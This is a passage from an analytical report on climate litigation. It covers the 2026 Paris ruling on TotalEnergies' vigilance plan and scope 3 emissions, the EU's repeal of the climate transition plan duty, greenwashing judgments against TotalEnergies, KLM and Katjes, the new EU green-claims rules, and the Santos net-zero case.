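Scope 3 emissions were harder to include because the law covers suppliers but does not mention customers. The court included them by treating them as a result of the group's own activities. It said that extracting, refining and selling oil inevitably leads to someone burning it, wherever and whenever that happens. It cited Finch, a 2024 case about an English oil project, in which the UK Supreme Court held that combustion emissions are within the control of whoever extracts the oil. The Paris court also noted that TotalEnergies accepted it could influence its customers' emissions through its investments and the mix of energy it sells. *TotalEnergies* (2026), a commentary from NYU's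 Stern business school, interprets this reasoning as a two-part test of how strong the causal link is between production and customers' emissions, and how much the company can influence those emissions.

TotalEnergies reported scope 3 emissions of 342 million tonnes of CO2 in 2024, compared with 34 million for scopes 1 and 2. The risk map left out scope 3, which was about 91 percent of the total.

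Much of the evidence against the company came from its own disclosures. It had reported scope 3 emissions since 2016, so it could hardly argue that they were too difficult to measure, and its sustainability report described how it was trying to reduce them. Debevoise's *French Duty of Vigilance Law* (2026), a law firm's briefing, advises companies to make their vigilance plans, sustainability reports and public climate commitments consistent. Some companies may respond by disclosing less, though EU reporting rules limit how much the largest ones can withhold.

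TotalEnergies has since appealed, and its best argument is about the role of its customers. It says that it does not decide whether a motorist drives a petrol or an electric car, and that the court's approach would require energy, defence, aeronautics and car companies to control what customers do with their products. The objection has some force, but it is stronger for some of these industries than for others. Petrol has almost no use except as fuel, although some oil becomes plastic or asphalt, so "inevitably" is slightly too strong. An airliner burns fuel whenever it flies. Whether a weapon harms anyone, and whom, depends much more on the buyer, so the causal link that convinced the court would be weaker for defence companies.

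### What the court ordered and what it refused

The court found the 2024 plan incomplete because its risk map omitted scope 3 emissions and the plan contained no measures to prevent, reduce or monitor them. It did not fault the measures on scopes 1 and 2, and nobody disputed that these were in line with the EU's 2030 climate package and the International Energy Agency's net-zero scenario.

The court ordered TotalEnergies to add scope 3 emissions to the risk map, along with measures relating to them, within six months of being formally served with the judgment. If the claimants served it promptly, the deadline falls around the end of December 2026. The order applies during an appeal unless a higher court suspends it. TotalEnergies also had to pay each of the five claimants €20,000 towards their costs.

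The claimants had asked for far more. They wanted TotalEnergies to cut either its oil and gas production or the related emissions across all three scopes, on one of the following pathways, in descending order of preference.

| Pathway requested | Base year | Gas by 2030 | Gas by 2050 | Oil by 2030 | Oil by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC pathway "P1", 2018 | 2010 | −25% | −74% | −37% | −87% |
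| International Energy Agency net-zero scenario | 2022 | −22% | −90% | −21% | −78% |
| Targets based on scientific consensus, with five-year milestones | – | No figure | No figure | No figure | No figure |

Under either of the first two pathways, TotalEnergies would also have had to give up every new field for which it had not made a final investment decision within six months of the judgment. The claimants wanted a penalty of 0.01 percent of average annual turnover for each day of delay, which is €20 million a day for a company with turnover of €200 billion.

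The court refused to order any of these cuts, an end to new projects, or the penalty. It wrote that "it is not for the court to set a target for TotalEnergies SE". Parliament had repeatedly made clear in its debates that companies would choose their own measures, and the 2017 law lets a judge order a company to comply with its duty to have a plan but does not let the judge write the plan. The court called the 1.5°C limit an important benchmark, but said the states in the Paris Agreement had set it for themselves.

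In the Shell appeal, the Hague court also found a duty to cut emissions but set no percentage, because it considered the evidence for a specific figure too weak. The Paris judges held that the statute gave them no power to set one, so better climate science would not have changed their decision.

The claimants also changed their own figures. In 2020 they asked TotalEnergies to produce 35 percent less oil and gas by 2040 than in 2019. In 2026 their preferred target was 37 percent less oil by 2030 than in 2010. They had reasons for the change, but it illustrates why a judge might not want to choose a target.

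Both sides welcomed the judgment. On the day it came out, TotalEnergies (2026) noted "with satisfaction" that the court had neither banned new projects nor required it to produce less. The company said it would add customers' emissions to its plan, drawing on its sustainability report. In a joint statement included in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *France TotalEnergies found liable for failing to fulfil its climate vigilance obligations*, the claimants called the ruling a milestone. The word "liable" in that title is misleading, because the court found only that the plan was incomplete and dismissed the claim under the article on liability.

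Notre Affaire à Tous (2026) also says that the court could still order TotalEnergies to take specific measures later. The formal ruling leaves some room for this, because the refusal to set a target appears in the court's reasoning, while the ruling reserves the remaining claims until the company has completed its plan. But the court has just explained why the vigilance law does not let it prescribe measures, so it is unlikely to prescribe them under the same law a few months later.

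TotalEnergies announced its appeal on 27 July. It makes the argument about customers and also argues, as the Public Prosecutor's Office had, that climate change is mainly a matter for states. By early December it had apparently not published a revised plan, and there was no sign that a higher court had suspended the order. The case returns to the pre-trial judge on 21 January 2027.

### Can a judge assess a plan without a target?

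Tigre sees two defensible views of what happens next. One is that the court will decide whether the new measures satisfy the statute but will not itself specify volumes, dates or investments. The other is that the court cannot judge whether scope 3 measures are adequate without comparing them with recognised climate pathways, which would raise the same problem as the Shell case.

Under the judgment, a court may check two requirements: the measures must be reasonable, concrete, consistent and suited to the risk map, and the company must carry them out. Most of these checks don't require a specific percentage for emissions cuts. A judge can see whether the plan contains any measures for customers' emissions, whether those measures have budgets and dates, and whether the company took the steps it had promised for last year.

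A judge can also compare the plan with the rest of the company's strategy, which could be awkward for TotalEnergies. Its main target for the energy it sells is to cut carbon intensity by 25 percent between 2015 and 2030, and it says it had achieved an 18 percent cut by the end of 2025. But according to the judgment, it expects its scope 3 emissions to rise from 342 million tonnes to around 400 million by 2030, an increase of about 17 percent. The claimants say it plans to raise oil and gas production by about 3 percent a year for five years, or about 16 percent in total. If TotalEnergies copies its sustainability report into the vigilance plan, the plan will identify customers' emissions as a serious risk and then set out a strategy that increases them.

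A judge could call that inconsistent without saying how far emissions have to fall. TotalEnergies would probably answer that emissions would have grown even more without its biofuels and electricity, or that some of its gas replaces coal. The judge would then have to decide whether reducing a risk means bringing it below today's level or only below what it would otherwise have been. That is still a choice about climate policy, but a much smaller one than choosing between 20 and 45 percent.

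Suppose instead that TotalEnergies promises to cut its total scope 3 emissions by 1 percent by 2030, with a budget and a timetable. The plan is concrete and consistent, and the company will probably carry it out. It is far too little, but only a comparison with an outside benchmark shows this. A judge might still reject a 1 percent cut as plainly inadequate, but that approach would not help a court decide whether 10 percent is enough, and a well-advised company will avoid setting an obviously inadequate target.

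The first of Tigre's two views therefore seems more likely to prevail, at least under the vigilance law. The court's press release, *Jugement du 25 juin 2026* (Tribunal judiciaire de Paris, 2026), also suggests this. It describes the next stage as a review of whether TotalEnergies has integrated the measures into its plan, and repeats that a judge cannot impose a target.

Alessandra Lehmen is more hopeful in Verfassungsblog's *Mapping the Future* (2026). She accepts that the company need not follow any particular pathway but argues that its measures "cannot be cosmetic", and that the real dispute over whether they are adequate will come in January. She thinks other countries could copy the model if the court assesses the measures seriously, but otherwise expects people to remember the judgment as important but inconclusive.

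A serious assessment could still take a long time to have any effect. If the new plan is inadequate, the court can order another one, and TotalEnergies can appeal again. The court set no penalty this time, so the claimants would have to ask for one again. The first round took more than six years, mostly because of procedural disputes that the parties won't need to repeat, but even a few rounds of two years each would last beyond 2030.

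The claimants have a second legal basis, which may prove more useful to them. Article 1252 of the French Civil Code allows a court to order "reasonable measures" to prevent ecological damage, and it doesn't leave the choice of measures to the company. The claimants asked for the same cuts under this article, but the court postponed that claim because it wanted to see the new plan first. In Verfassungsblog's *Corporate Duty of Vigilance in Climate Litigation* (2026), Marta Torre-Schaub stresses that the court did not reject the claim. She thinks the judgment reads the duty broadly but shows restraint about the judge's role.

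Article 1252 would remove the obstacle that parliament put into the vigilance law, but the claimants would face others. TotalEnergies says that they must prove it did something unlawful, and that selling oil and gas is legal. The claimants say that they do not have to prove fault, only an objectively unlawful situation, a risk of damage and a link between the two. If they win that argument, the judges will have to decide what share of the global cut in emissions one company must make, which is the issue on which Milieudefensie lost in The Hague.

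The substitution argument, that competitors would sell whatever fuel the company stopped producing, would also matter if a court considered limiting production. It has hardly mattered in Paris so far, because adding emissions to a risk map doesn't depend on what competitors would sell. TotalEnergies has already argued that the cuts the claimants want would do nothing to prevent climate change.

### The EU duty that no company ever had to meet

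The French law contains no climate benchmark, which is a large part of the difficulty. EU law briefly had one in the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, adopted on 13 June 2024. The directive required member states to pass laws much like the French one, and its Article 22 added a separate duty to adopt a climate transition plan and put it into effect. According to the sustainability organisation Preferred by Nature (2025), the plan had to make the company's business model and strategy compatible with limiting warming to 1.5°C.

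The plan only had to aim at this result "through best efforts", and the preamble described the duty as an obligation of means and not of results. But the plan also needed targets for 2030 and every five years up to 2050, including, where appropriate, absolute targets for all three scopes. The claimants in the TotalEnergies case asked for nearly the same thing in their last alternative request, the one without figures.

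Article 22 would have made the hypothetical 1 percent plan easier to challenge, though it would not have settled how much any one company must cut. The company would have had to explain how 1 percent was compatible with limiting warming to 1.5°C. Under the French law, a court instead has to explain why 1 percent is unreasonable for a company that may choose its own measures.

No company ever had to comply, because the EU repealed the article before it took effect. The repeal was part of the first "Omnibus", a package of amendments meant to reduce the burden of sustainability rules. Linklaters' *EU Omnibus I Directive published in the Official Journal of the EU* confirms that the transition plan requirement was removed. According to DLA Piper's *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive*, the European Parliament approved the text on 16 December 2025, the Council of member states approved it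 on 24 February 2026, and it entered into force on 18 March.

| | Directive as adopted in 2024 | After the 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies covered | More than 1,000 employees and €450 million turnover | More than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion turnover |
| Climate transition plan | Adopt it and put it into effect | No duty |
| Liability to victims | Common EU rules | Left to national law |
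| Start date | In stages from 2027 | July 2029 for all companies |

The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026) calls the rules on transition plans disproportionate, mainly because of the administrative burden on companies and supervisory authorities, and says they "could lead to legal uncertainty". The concern about legal uncertainty was fair because, as the Shell litigation had shown, nobody had an agreed method for deciding whether one company's strategy was compatible with a global temperature limit. The EU could have dealt with this by adopting pathways for each sector, but it removed the duty instead. *CSDDD after Omnibus I*, by the environmental law group ClientEarth, treats the change as part of a wider retreat from the EU's climate programme.

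Large companies must still report on sustainability, but describing a climate plan in a report is different from having to adopt one and carry it out. After the Shell appeal, Nollkaemper expected the directive to determine what Shell must do, but the repeal has made that expectation out of date. Claimants can still use the rest of the directive as evidence of what a careful company does, but not the repealed provision, which was its most specific on climate.

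TotalEnergies argued before the Paris court that the EU had dealt with climate change separately from other environmental risks, in Article 22, and was now repealing even that article. The court answered that the repeal affected only the transition plan, not the general due diligence duties. Lehmen concludes that the court has protected the French law from rollbacks at EU level.

That is too optimistic, because the judges can protect their interpretation only while the law stays as it is. The judgment treats the Omnibus as a proposal, although it had been in force for three months. The final text says that the directive is no reason to lower existing national protection of the environment or climate, but it lets member states adjust their existing due diligence laws, "in particular their scope", to align them with the directive. It also stops states from introducing general due diligence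 duties that diverge from many of the directive's main provisions.

France has until 26 July 2028 to bring its law into line with the directive. According to TotalEnergies, the directive does not cover what customers do with a product. If parliament narrowed the 2017 law to match, the scope 3 ruling could lose its legal basis even if it survives the appeal. The directive still allows more specific national rules to protect the climate, so parliament could instead write into law the benchmark that the Paris court said it could not supply.

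## Net-zero claims as misleading advertising

A company that advertises a climate target can break the law on misleading advertising even where no statute requires it to have a target. Claimants only have to show that the advertisement is likely to mislead customers, not how far the company should cut its emissions, which is the question on which Milieudefensie lost in The Hague. These cases are therefore easier to win than cases seeking emissions cuts, but the winner usually gets much less.

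TotalEnergies lost a case of this kind in October 2025, eight months before the same Paris court found its vigilance plan incomplete. According to Columbia Law School's *Greenwashing on Trial* (2025), this was the first time a court held a major oil and gas company accountable for greenwashing its climate strategy.

### How a court decides that a claim is misleading

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 sets common rules on misleading advertising for EU countries, and each country has written them into its own law. Suppose a gas supplier announces, on the web page where households sign up, that it aims for net zero by 2050. A court would assess this claim in four steps.

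It would start by asking whether the statement is a commercial practice, meaning something "directly connected with the promotion, sale or supply of a product" to consumers. A sign-up page qualifies, but a sustainability report usually does not, because companies write it for investors and often have to publish it by law. The rules apply, however, if the company reuses material from the report in its consumer marketing, according to the European Commission's *Questions & Answers* (2026), which is guidance that does not bind courts.

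The court then decides what the statement means to an average consumer, whom the law defines as reasonably well informed, observant and careful. In its judgment on the airline KLM, the District Court of Amsterdam (2024) said that this consumer will look up further information if necessary, but will not always be able to piece it together from several sources. Pictures and colours also affect the meaning.

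Next, the court compares that meaning with the facts. A claim can mislead because it is false, so vague that consumers read too much into it, or incomplete in a way that matters, so even a literally true sentence can be misleading. The company must have evidence for its claims, and Dutch law puts the burden of proving them on the company. This helps campaigners a good deal, whereas in the Shell case Milieudefensie had to prove its own figures.

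Finally, the statement must be likely to lead the average consumer to a decision she would not otherwise have made, such as signing up with this supplier. The claimant does not have to prove that any customer was actually misled.

### When a promise about 2050 misleads people today

Nobody can prove in 2026 that a company will miss a target for 2050, but a court can check what the promise implies about the present. A customer who reads that a gas supplier aims for net zero will probably assume that the supplier has worked out roughly how to get there and has started.

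A climate pledge can mislead if the company has no realistic plan to meet it. KLM, for example, wrote on its website that it was committed to the goals of the Paris Agreement and invited readers to join it "for a more sustainable future". The Amsterdam court held that these statements made KLM's own climate goals sound achievable, but that KLM gave nothing concrete or measurable to support that impression.

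A company may also have a detailed plan that conflicts with what customers expect from a net-zero promise. For example, if an oil company advertises net zero while developing new oil fields, customers are likely to misunderstand what it is doing.

A company may also promise net zero without saying that the promise depends on its customers no longer buying petrol. Oil companies tend to shorten this condition to a few words, such as Shell's "in step with society" and TotalEnergies' "together with society". A household choosing an electricity supplier probably won't recognise such a phrase as a condition, though a lawyer may.

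### The 2025 judgment against TotalEnergies

In May 2021 the oil company Total renamed itself TotalEnergies and ran a large publicity campaign about its new strategy. Greenpeace France, Friends of the Earth France and Notre Affaire à Tous sued the parent company and its French electricity and gas subsidiary in March 2022. According to Linklaters, they challenged 44 communications with claims about carbon neutrality and the energy transition, fossil gas, and biofuels. The Judicial Court of Paris (2025) assessed each one and found three unlawful.

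| Subject | Challenged | Did not contain the disputed claims | Contained them, but did not promote a product | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon neutrality and the energy transition | 30 | 18 | 9 | 3 |
| Fossil gas | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Biofuels | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 44 | 24 | 17 | 3 |

All three misleading statements came from the website where the subsidiary sells electricity and gas to households. In the first, the group announced the new name and said it aimed to be carbon neutral by 2050 and to become a major player in the energy transition. Offers such as charging a car at home with green electricity followed on the same pages. The second statement was on a page giving customers five good reasons to choose the company. The third described an ambition to provide "more energy, less emissions" and was still online at the time of the judgment.

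TotalEnergies argued that an "ambition" is not a commitment, but the court held that consumers see no difference between the two. The ruling matters well beyond this case because companies choose words like "ambition" and "aim" partly to avoid legal obligations.

The company also argued that it could define its own path to carbon neutrality, since no law or scientific consensus prescribes a single one. The court did not dispute that a company might do this. But TotalEnergies had presented its goal as a response to climate change pursued "together with society", and its board had explained the goal in 2021 by referring to the Paris Agreement. Consumers would therefore understand carbon neutrality in the Paris sense, as a global goal. The phrase "together with society" did not work as a warning that the goal depended on others, and if anything it strengthened the association with the Paris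 Agreement.

The court then compared this meaning with the company's strategy. It cited the International Energy Agency's 2021 scenario, which has no new oil and gas fields beyond those already approved, and UN reports calling for less fossil fuel production. TotalEnergies was developing new fields and expected its total energy production, including electricity, to grow by 4 percent a year from 2023 to 2030. The court declined to judge the company's claim that it could do this and still cut emissions, but found that it had misled consumers by not telling them it was following its own scenario, which included continued investment in oil and gas.

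Milieudefensie had been unable to use the same scenario as a legal standard for Shell in The Hague. The Paris judges did not have to decide whether TotalEnergies was obliged to follow the scenario, because it helped to show what customers would wrongly believe about the company. The judges had to assume that an average customer connects carbon neutrality with producing less oil and gas, which is plausible even if few customers have heard of the scenario.

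The evidence on purchasing decisions was thinner. In a survey commissioned by TotalEnergies, French consumers named price as the decisive factor in choosing energy. The court replied that consumers are still guided by price but increasingly consider the environment too. It cited a new EU directive but no survey to support this. Still, TotalEnergies had listed its carbon neutrality goal on a page of reasons to choose the company, so it could hardly argue that the goal didn't matter to customers.

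### What TotalEnergies could go on saying

The court rejected most of the claims because of where the statements appeared and what they were for. TotalEnergies had written about its carbon neutrality goal on its corporate website, in the press and on social media, but the judges regarded these messages as information about its new name and strategy. They took the same view of a Facebook and Instagram post defending two controversial oil projects in Africa.

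The court also excluded the claims about gas and biofuels on this ground. In a 2021 video on Facebook and Instagram, for example, the company called gas abundant, cheap and an essential complement to renewable energy. The claimants said that leaks of methane, a powerful greenhouse gas, can make imported liquefied gas as harmful as coal. The court did not rule on this dispute because it found no direct link between the video and the sale of gas to consumers.

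This is the most doubtful part of the judgment. Companies advertise their brands as well as their products, and a firm that sells gas to households has a commercial reason to tell Facebook users that gas is cheap and clean. The Amsterdam court had applied the same EU rules to KLM's "Fly Responsibly" campaign, although KLM described it as mainly an awareness campaign. Osborne Clarke's *Communication on carbon neutrality ambitions Challenges and risk* (2025) cautions that commercial and institutional communication can't always be clearly separated. Even so, the ruling gives companies a reason to move climate claims from their sales pages to their corporate pages.

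TotalEnergies had to remove the one statement still online within a month of being notified, or pay €10,000 for each day of delay, for up to 180 days. It also had to display a link to the ruling on the home page of its sales website for 180 days, with the same penalty for delay. The three groups received €8,000 each in damages and €15,000 together towards their costs, a total of €39,000.

The groups had also asked for every future climate advertisement to include a message about fossil fuels and the company's own production plans. The court saw no need to restrict future communications. The groups had relied on Article 1252 of the Civil Code as an alternative, but the court found no proof that the messages about gas and biofuels had caused ecological damage.

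### KLM's 15 misleading statements

FossielVrij, a Dutch foundation that campaigns against fossil fuels, sued KLM in July 2022 over 19 statements. On 20 March 2024 the Amsterdam court found 15 of them misleading.

Some of the claims were too vague. A poster at Schiphol Airport showed a child on a swing in front of water and mountains, and invited travellers to join KLM in creating a more sustainable future. KLM did not explain what the environmental benefit was or how buying a plane ticket would contribute to it. The court said a company that uses a term as vague as "sustainable" has to make clear what it means, but it did not ban the word.

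Other statements gave too rosy a picture of real measures. KLM called sustainable aviation fuel, made from renewable raw materials, a "promising solution". On the same page, it acknowledged that this fuel covered less than 1 percent of its consumption. KLM also described a passenger flight on synthetic kerosene as an important milestone, without making clear that it was an experiment. The company told the court that no similar flights had followed and none were planned.

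The court also criticised CO2ZERO, which let passengers pay towards reforestation or alternative fuel. The name suggested that passengers could cancel out the emissions from their flights, but planting trees does not reduce what the aircraft emits, and nobody knows whether the trees will remain. The court found no direct link between a passenger's payment and the effect of her own flight.

The four statements that survived show what a company can safely say. The first was a graph of KLM's past emissions and its 2030 ambition, which FossielVrij had not shown to be wrong. The second addressed business customers, whom the consumer rules do not cover. The third said only that people who decide to fly can reduce their impact, and the fourth called on the whole industry to cooperate.

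KLM also had targets that the Science Based Targets initiative had validated. It aimed to cut its emissions by 12 percent between 2019 and 2030, and its emissions per passenger-kilometre by 30 percent. Meeting both targets would still allow about 26 percent more passenger-kilometres (0.88 ÷ 0.70 = 1.26). Validation did not help KLM in court, because the airline had not based its specific claims on these targets.

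FossielVrij argued that KLM should have told customers it was counting on growth in air traffic, which FossielVrij considered incompatible with the Paris Agreement. A similar argument succeeded against TotalEnergies a year and a half later, but the Amsterdam judges in the KLM case said that nobody could blame an airline for not aiming to fly less. Courts therefore won't necessarily find a climate promise misleading because the company's growth strategy contradicts it. The outcome may depend on how clearly the company invoked the Paris goals, and on the judges.

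KLM had stopped using all the advertisements before the judgment, and this determined the outcome. The court declared the 15 statements unlawful and ordered KLM to pay about €18,000 in costs, but otherwise required nothing. It refused the following requests:

- **A ban on the statements:** KLM had dropped them, and nothing suggested it would use them again.
- **A ban on similar statements:** Nobody could tell in advance which future statements would be misleading, and such a broad ban might deter KLM from lawful speech.
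- **An order to remove them:** This would have been pointless for advertisements that KLM no longer ran.
- **A correction:** FossielVrij had not shown that the old advertisements still affected purchases, and the court expected the press to cover the ruling widely.
- **A warning that flying is not sustainable:** Consumer law gave the court no basis for ordering one.

The first refusal follows the Dutch rule that protected Shell on its scope 1 and 2 emissions. But an advertiser can remove the threat of a future breach within hours, whereas Shell needed years of falling emissions.

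### "Climate neutral" sweets

In February 2021 the German sweet maker Katjes advertised in a food industry magazine that it now made all its products "in a climate-neutral manner". Its factories still emitted CO2. As DW's *German court rules against 'climate neutral' fruit gum ad* (2024) explains, Katjes compensated for these emissions by supporting climate protection projects. A German association that combats unfair competition sued. It lost in the lower courts but won in the Federal Court of Justice on 27 June 2024.

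"Climate neutral" can mean either that a company produces something without emissions or that it offsets the emissions it produces, as Ruttloff and Wagner (2024) discuss in *Klarstellung durch den BGH*. Katjes had referred readers to the website of ClimatePartner, the firm through which it supported the projects. According to Mayer Brown (2024), the court held that this was not enough, and that a company using an ambiguous term has to explain it in the advertisement itself. The court considered the distinction important because offsetting emissions is not equivalent to avoiding them.

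Mondaq's *The "klimaneutral" decision of the German Federal Court of Justice* notes that the decision was the court's first on product advertising that uses the term, and applied strict requirements of accuracy and clarity. The environment agency Umweltbundesamt has since won a case against a German coach company that let passengers pay to offset their journeys. The company stated the price but obscured how much CO2 the payment was supposed to offset.

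Under the Katjes ruling, a company could still call a product climate neutral on the basis of offsets if it disclosed the offsets clearly enough. Companies lost that option in consumer advertising in September 2026.

### The new EU rules on future targets and offsets

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/825* adds specific rules on environmental claims to the general test. Member states had to apply them from 27 September 2026. Germany had passed the necessary legislation in February, according to the EU Ecolabel's *EmpCo Directive to combat greenwashing*.

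| Claim | New rule | Must the claim be likely to affect a purchase? |
|---|---|---|
| A future result, such as "net zero by 2050" | Misleading without public commitments, a realistic plan and independent checks | Yes |
| A general claim, such as "climate friendly", with no clear explanation alongside it | Banned unless the company can show recognised excellent environmental performance | No |
| A claim about a whole product or business that is true only of part of it | Banned | No |
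| A product has a neutral, reduced or positive climate impact because of offsets | Banned | No |

The rule on future results applies to net-zero pledges. A company that uses one in its marketing must make clear, objective, verifiable and public commitments. These must be set out in a detailed and realistic plan with measurable targets, deadlines and the necessary resources, such as a budget. An independent expert must check progress regularly, and consumers must be able to see the findings.

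A hypothetical carmaker advertises that it will be carbon neutral by 2040. It publishes a target for 2030 and a budget for converting its factories, and hires an expert to review the plan every year. In 2029 the expert reports that the conversion is three years late and that the company has spent half the budget elsewhere. If the carmaker neither brings the plan back on course nor openly revises it, a court could find that it no longer has a realistic plan with the resources to carry it out. The carmaker would then have to stop advertising the target.

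This test is much more demanding than the one a judge could apply under the 2005 rules. Many large companies would struggle to pass it because they have a target but no concrete plan. Independent reports would also save claimants some of the work of finding out what a company is doing.

Oddly, the EU had repealed the duty to adopt a climate transition plan only six months before these rules began to apply. Unlike that duty, the new rules don't tie a company's plan to the 1.5°C limit. They only require the plan to be realistic for the target the company has chosen, however weak.

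TotalEnergies argued in Paris that it already met the new standard because it had a plan, indicators and outside verification. The court did not have to decide whether this was true, since the directive did not yet apply. A court facing the question now will have to determine whether a net-zero plan is realistic when it includes years of growth in oil and gas production and depends on what the rest of society does.

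The ban on offset claims is simpler to apply. According to the directive's preamble, offsetting emissions elsewhere is not equivalent to reducing the impact of the product itself. Services also count as products under EU consumer law, so an airline can no longer tell passengers that tree planting makes their flight carbon neutral, even if it explains the calculation. Katjes could not print its old claim on a bag of sweets either. Companies may still advertise that they pay for climate projects if they don't mislead anyone about the effect. The ban covers only products, so a claim that a whole company will become carbon neutral with the help of offsets falls under the other rules.

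National authorities enforce these rules alongside the courts, and A&O Shearman expects some to be stricter than others. Ireland's consumer authority can issue compliance notices and apply for prohibition orders, while the Dutch authority can impose fines. The new rules do not cover corporate communication unconnected with selling to consumers, so they would not have changed the court's decision on the 17 statements it treated as information.

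### JBS and Delta in the United States

American cases rely mainly on state consumer law, which follows a similar logic. In February 2024 New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, sued the US arm of JBS, the world's largest meat company, over its promise to reach net zero by 2040. JBS had advertised in *The New York Times* in 2021 that bacon, chicken wings and steak with net-zero emissions were possible. James alleged that JBS had no viable plan to meet its target, had not calculated all the emissions in its supply chain when it made the promise, and intended to produce more meat.

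The parties settled in November 2025, so no court decided whether JBS's original promise was misleading. JBS agreed to pay $1.1 million, which will support climate-friendly farming in New York, and to report to the Attorney General annually for three years. It also agreed to describe net zero by 2040 as a goal or ambition instead of a pledge or commitment.

The agreement on wording is hard to reconcile with the Paris judgment of two weeks earlier, in which the court held that "ambition" and "commitment" mean the same to a consumer. The Paris court's view seems closer to how people read advertisements, since few shoppers would expect less of a meat company because it had replaced "we pledge" with "our goal is". New York obtained more money and supervision than the French claimants did, but JBS can keep advertising the target in softer language.

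The case against Delta Air Lines concerns a claim about the present. Delta announced in 2020 that it would become the first carbon-neutral airline, relying heavily on offsets. In May 2023 a California customer, Mayanna Berrin, brought a proposed class action on behalf of everyone in the same position. She said the offsets did not cancel out Delta's emissions, partly because many of the projects would have gone ahead anyway, and that she would not have paid as much for her tickets if she had known. Delta argued that the federal law deregulating airlines barred the claim, but in March 2024 a judge allowed the core of it to proceed.

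Delta's claim to be carbon neutral was either true or false on the day Berrin bought her ticket, so her case doesn't depend on a prediction. Her lawyers do have to show that customers paid more because of the claim, and how much more. If the claim added $2 to the price of a ticket and the class covered ten million tickets, Delta would owe $20 million, far more than TotalEnergies had to pay. A large enough award might make companies check their claims more carefully, but it would compensate passengers for an inflated price, not for the emissions from their flights.

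### Stopping the statement, not the emissions

A company can comply with nearly all of these orders by changing a web page. Consumer law protects a customer's ability to make an informed choice, so TotalEnergies did not have to produce less oil or gas, and KLM did not have to cancel any flights. The Paris court stressed that it was assessing what consumers would understand, not whether TotalEnergies' activities contradicted its ambition from the company's own point of view.

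FossielVrij argued that green claims reassure people who would otherwise fly less, and hoped that more honest advertising would therefore reduce emissions. KLM replied that its advertisements might at most persuade someone to choose KLM over another airline. If KLM is right, removing a misleading advertisement changes which airline people choose but not how many people fly. This is a version of Shell's substitution argument. The Amsterdam court did not have to settle the question. Advertising probably affects demand more for holiday flights, which are easy to give up, than for gas, which a household with a gas boiler needs until it replaces the boiler.

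A company can also stop making the claim, and some have withdrawn their pledges. The 2024 directive makes it harder to advertise a target without a plan, but only while the company advertises the target. If the imaginary carmaker stops mentioning 2040 in its marketing, it no longer needs the budget or the annual review under these rules. An oil company that makes no environmental claims to consumers has no duties under them, however much it emits.

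## Net-zero promises made to investors

Consumer law rarely covers a climate target that a company announces only in an annual report or an investor briefing. Investor protection law does, but the test for liability is different. Companies have to tell shareholders what they expect to happen, and many honest forecasts turn out wrong, so a company is not normally liable just for missing a target. It can be liable if it had no reasonable grounds for the target when it announced it.

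Courts also expect shareholders to know more than households do. The Paris court that ruled against TotalEnergies's advertising did not expect households to recognise "together with society" as a condition. Courts do expect shareholders to know, for example, that a company will revise a twenty-year strategy as circumstances change, though they don't treat every shareholder as an expert.

The leading case is *Australasian Centre for Corporate Responsibility v Santos Limited*, in which an Australian shareholder group challenged a gas producer's plan to reach net zero by 2040. Justice Natalie Markovic dismissed the claim in full on 17 February 2026.

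### How the law treats predictions

A forward-looking statement describes a company's expectations, plans or aims, such as a profit forecast or an emissions target. In the United States, the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protects listed companies from many private lawsuits over such statements. A company is protected if it identifies the statement as forward-looking and adds meaningful cautions about what could go wrong. It is also protected if the claimant can't prove that whoever made the statement actually knew it was false. Most American courts require a company to meet only one of these conditions.

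Suppose an airline tells investors it will cut its emissions by 30 percent by 2035 by switching to alternative fuel. A warning that the fuel is scarce and costs several times as much as kerosene would probably be a meaningful caution, but "actual results may differ" would not. No caution protects a false statement about the present, such as a claim that the airline has already signed contracts for the fuel. Even a meaningful caution doesn't stop the US securities regulator from suing.

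Australian law is stricter on paper. It treats a company's statement about a future matter as misleading if the company had no reasonable grounds for it, and it presumes there were none unless the company produces evidence that there were. But once Santos had produced evidence, the judge repeatedly asked whether ACCR had shown that Santos's assumptions were unreasonable.

The test works because a prediction usually implies that the speaker believes it now and has a basis for it, and a court can check both without waiting until 2040. The court considers what the company knew on the day it spoke and whether those facts would have persuaded a reasonable person. Sincere belief is not enough, and a company that guessed without any basis can't defend itself by showing that it guessed right. Later events matter only as evidence of how likely the outcome was at the time. How carefully the company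 prepared its prediction doesn't prove whether its grounds were good.

Warnings matter in Australia too, because they change the claim that a company must have grounds for. A company that says "we will reach net zero" needs a stronger basis than one that says "we can reach net zero if a market for hydrogen develops".

### What Santos told its shareholders

The Australasian Centre for Corporate Responsibility (ACCR), which buys shares in high-emitting companies and presses them to change, sued Santos in 2021. It asked for declarations and an injunction but no damages. Lawyers considered the suit the first in the world to allege that a net-zero target was misleading rather than merely inadequate, according to Mallesons' *A lesson on climate disclosures*.

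The case concerned Santos's investor presentation from December 2020 and its annual report and climate report from February 2021. In them, Santos announced it would cut its scope 1 and 2 emissions by 26 to 30 percent by 2030 and reach net zero by 2040. Neither target covered customers' emissions from burning its gas, which ACCR put at 28.6 million tonnes in 2019–20. Santos called its plan "clear and credible", and its chief executive, Kevin Gallagher, called it "realistic" and "doable". Santos also wrote that natural gas provided "clean energy", and that it could make "zero-emissions" hydrogen from gas by capturing the CO2 and storing it underground.

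The judge held that when a company says it has a plan to reach net zero by 2040, it is stating where it expects its emissions to be in 2040. She rejected Santos's argument that a target is only a present intention and so falls outside the rule on future matters. Other companies with net-zero targets in Australia will find it hard to avoid the reasonable-grounds test by calling those targets intentions.

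### The assumptions behind the roadmap

The roadmap began with emissions of 5.0 million tonnes a year, which would rise to 5.9 million by 2025 as production grew and then stay flat until 2040. Santos's planning data showed emissions of about 5.9 million tonnes in 2030 from producing the equivalent of about 103 million barrels of oil, but the company intended to produce 120 million. It was therefore assuming that about 17 million extra barrels would add no emissions. Gallagher had ordered the change in August 2020, shortly before a board meeting. Ying Luo, who prepared the figures, wrote to a colleague that the flat emissions had "effectively no basis".

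The judge accepted Santos's answer that it could choose fields with less CO2. Its existing projects emitted roughly 52,000 to 55,000 tonnes per million barrels, while its possible new ones would emit 27,000 to 36,000. These figures only partly support her conclusion, because 17 million barrels from new fields would still emit about 500,000 to 600,000 tonnes a year, so Santos would also have had to replace some of its existing production with cleaner fields.

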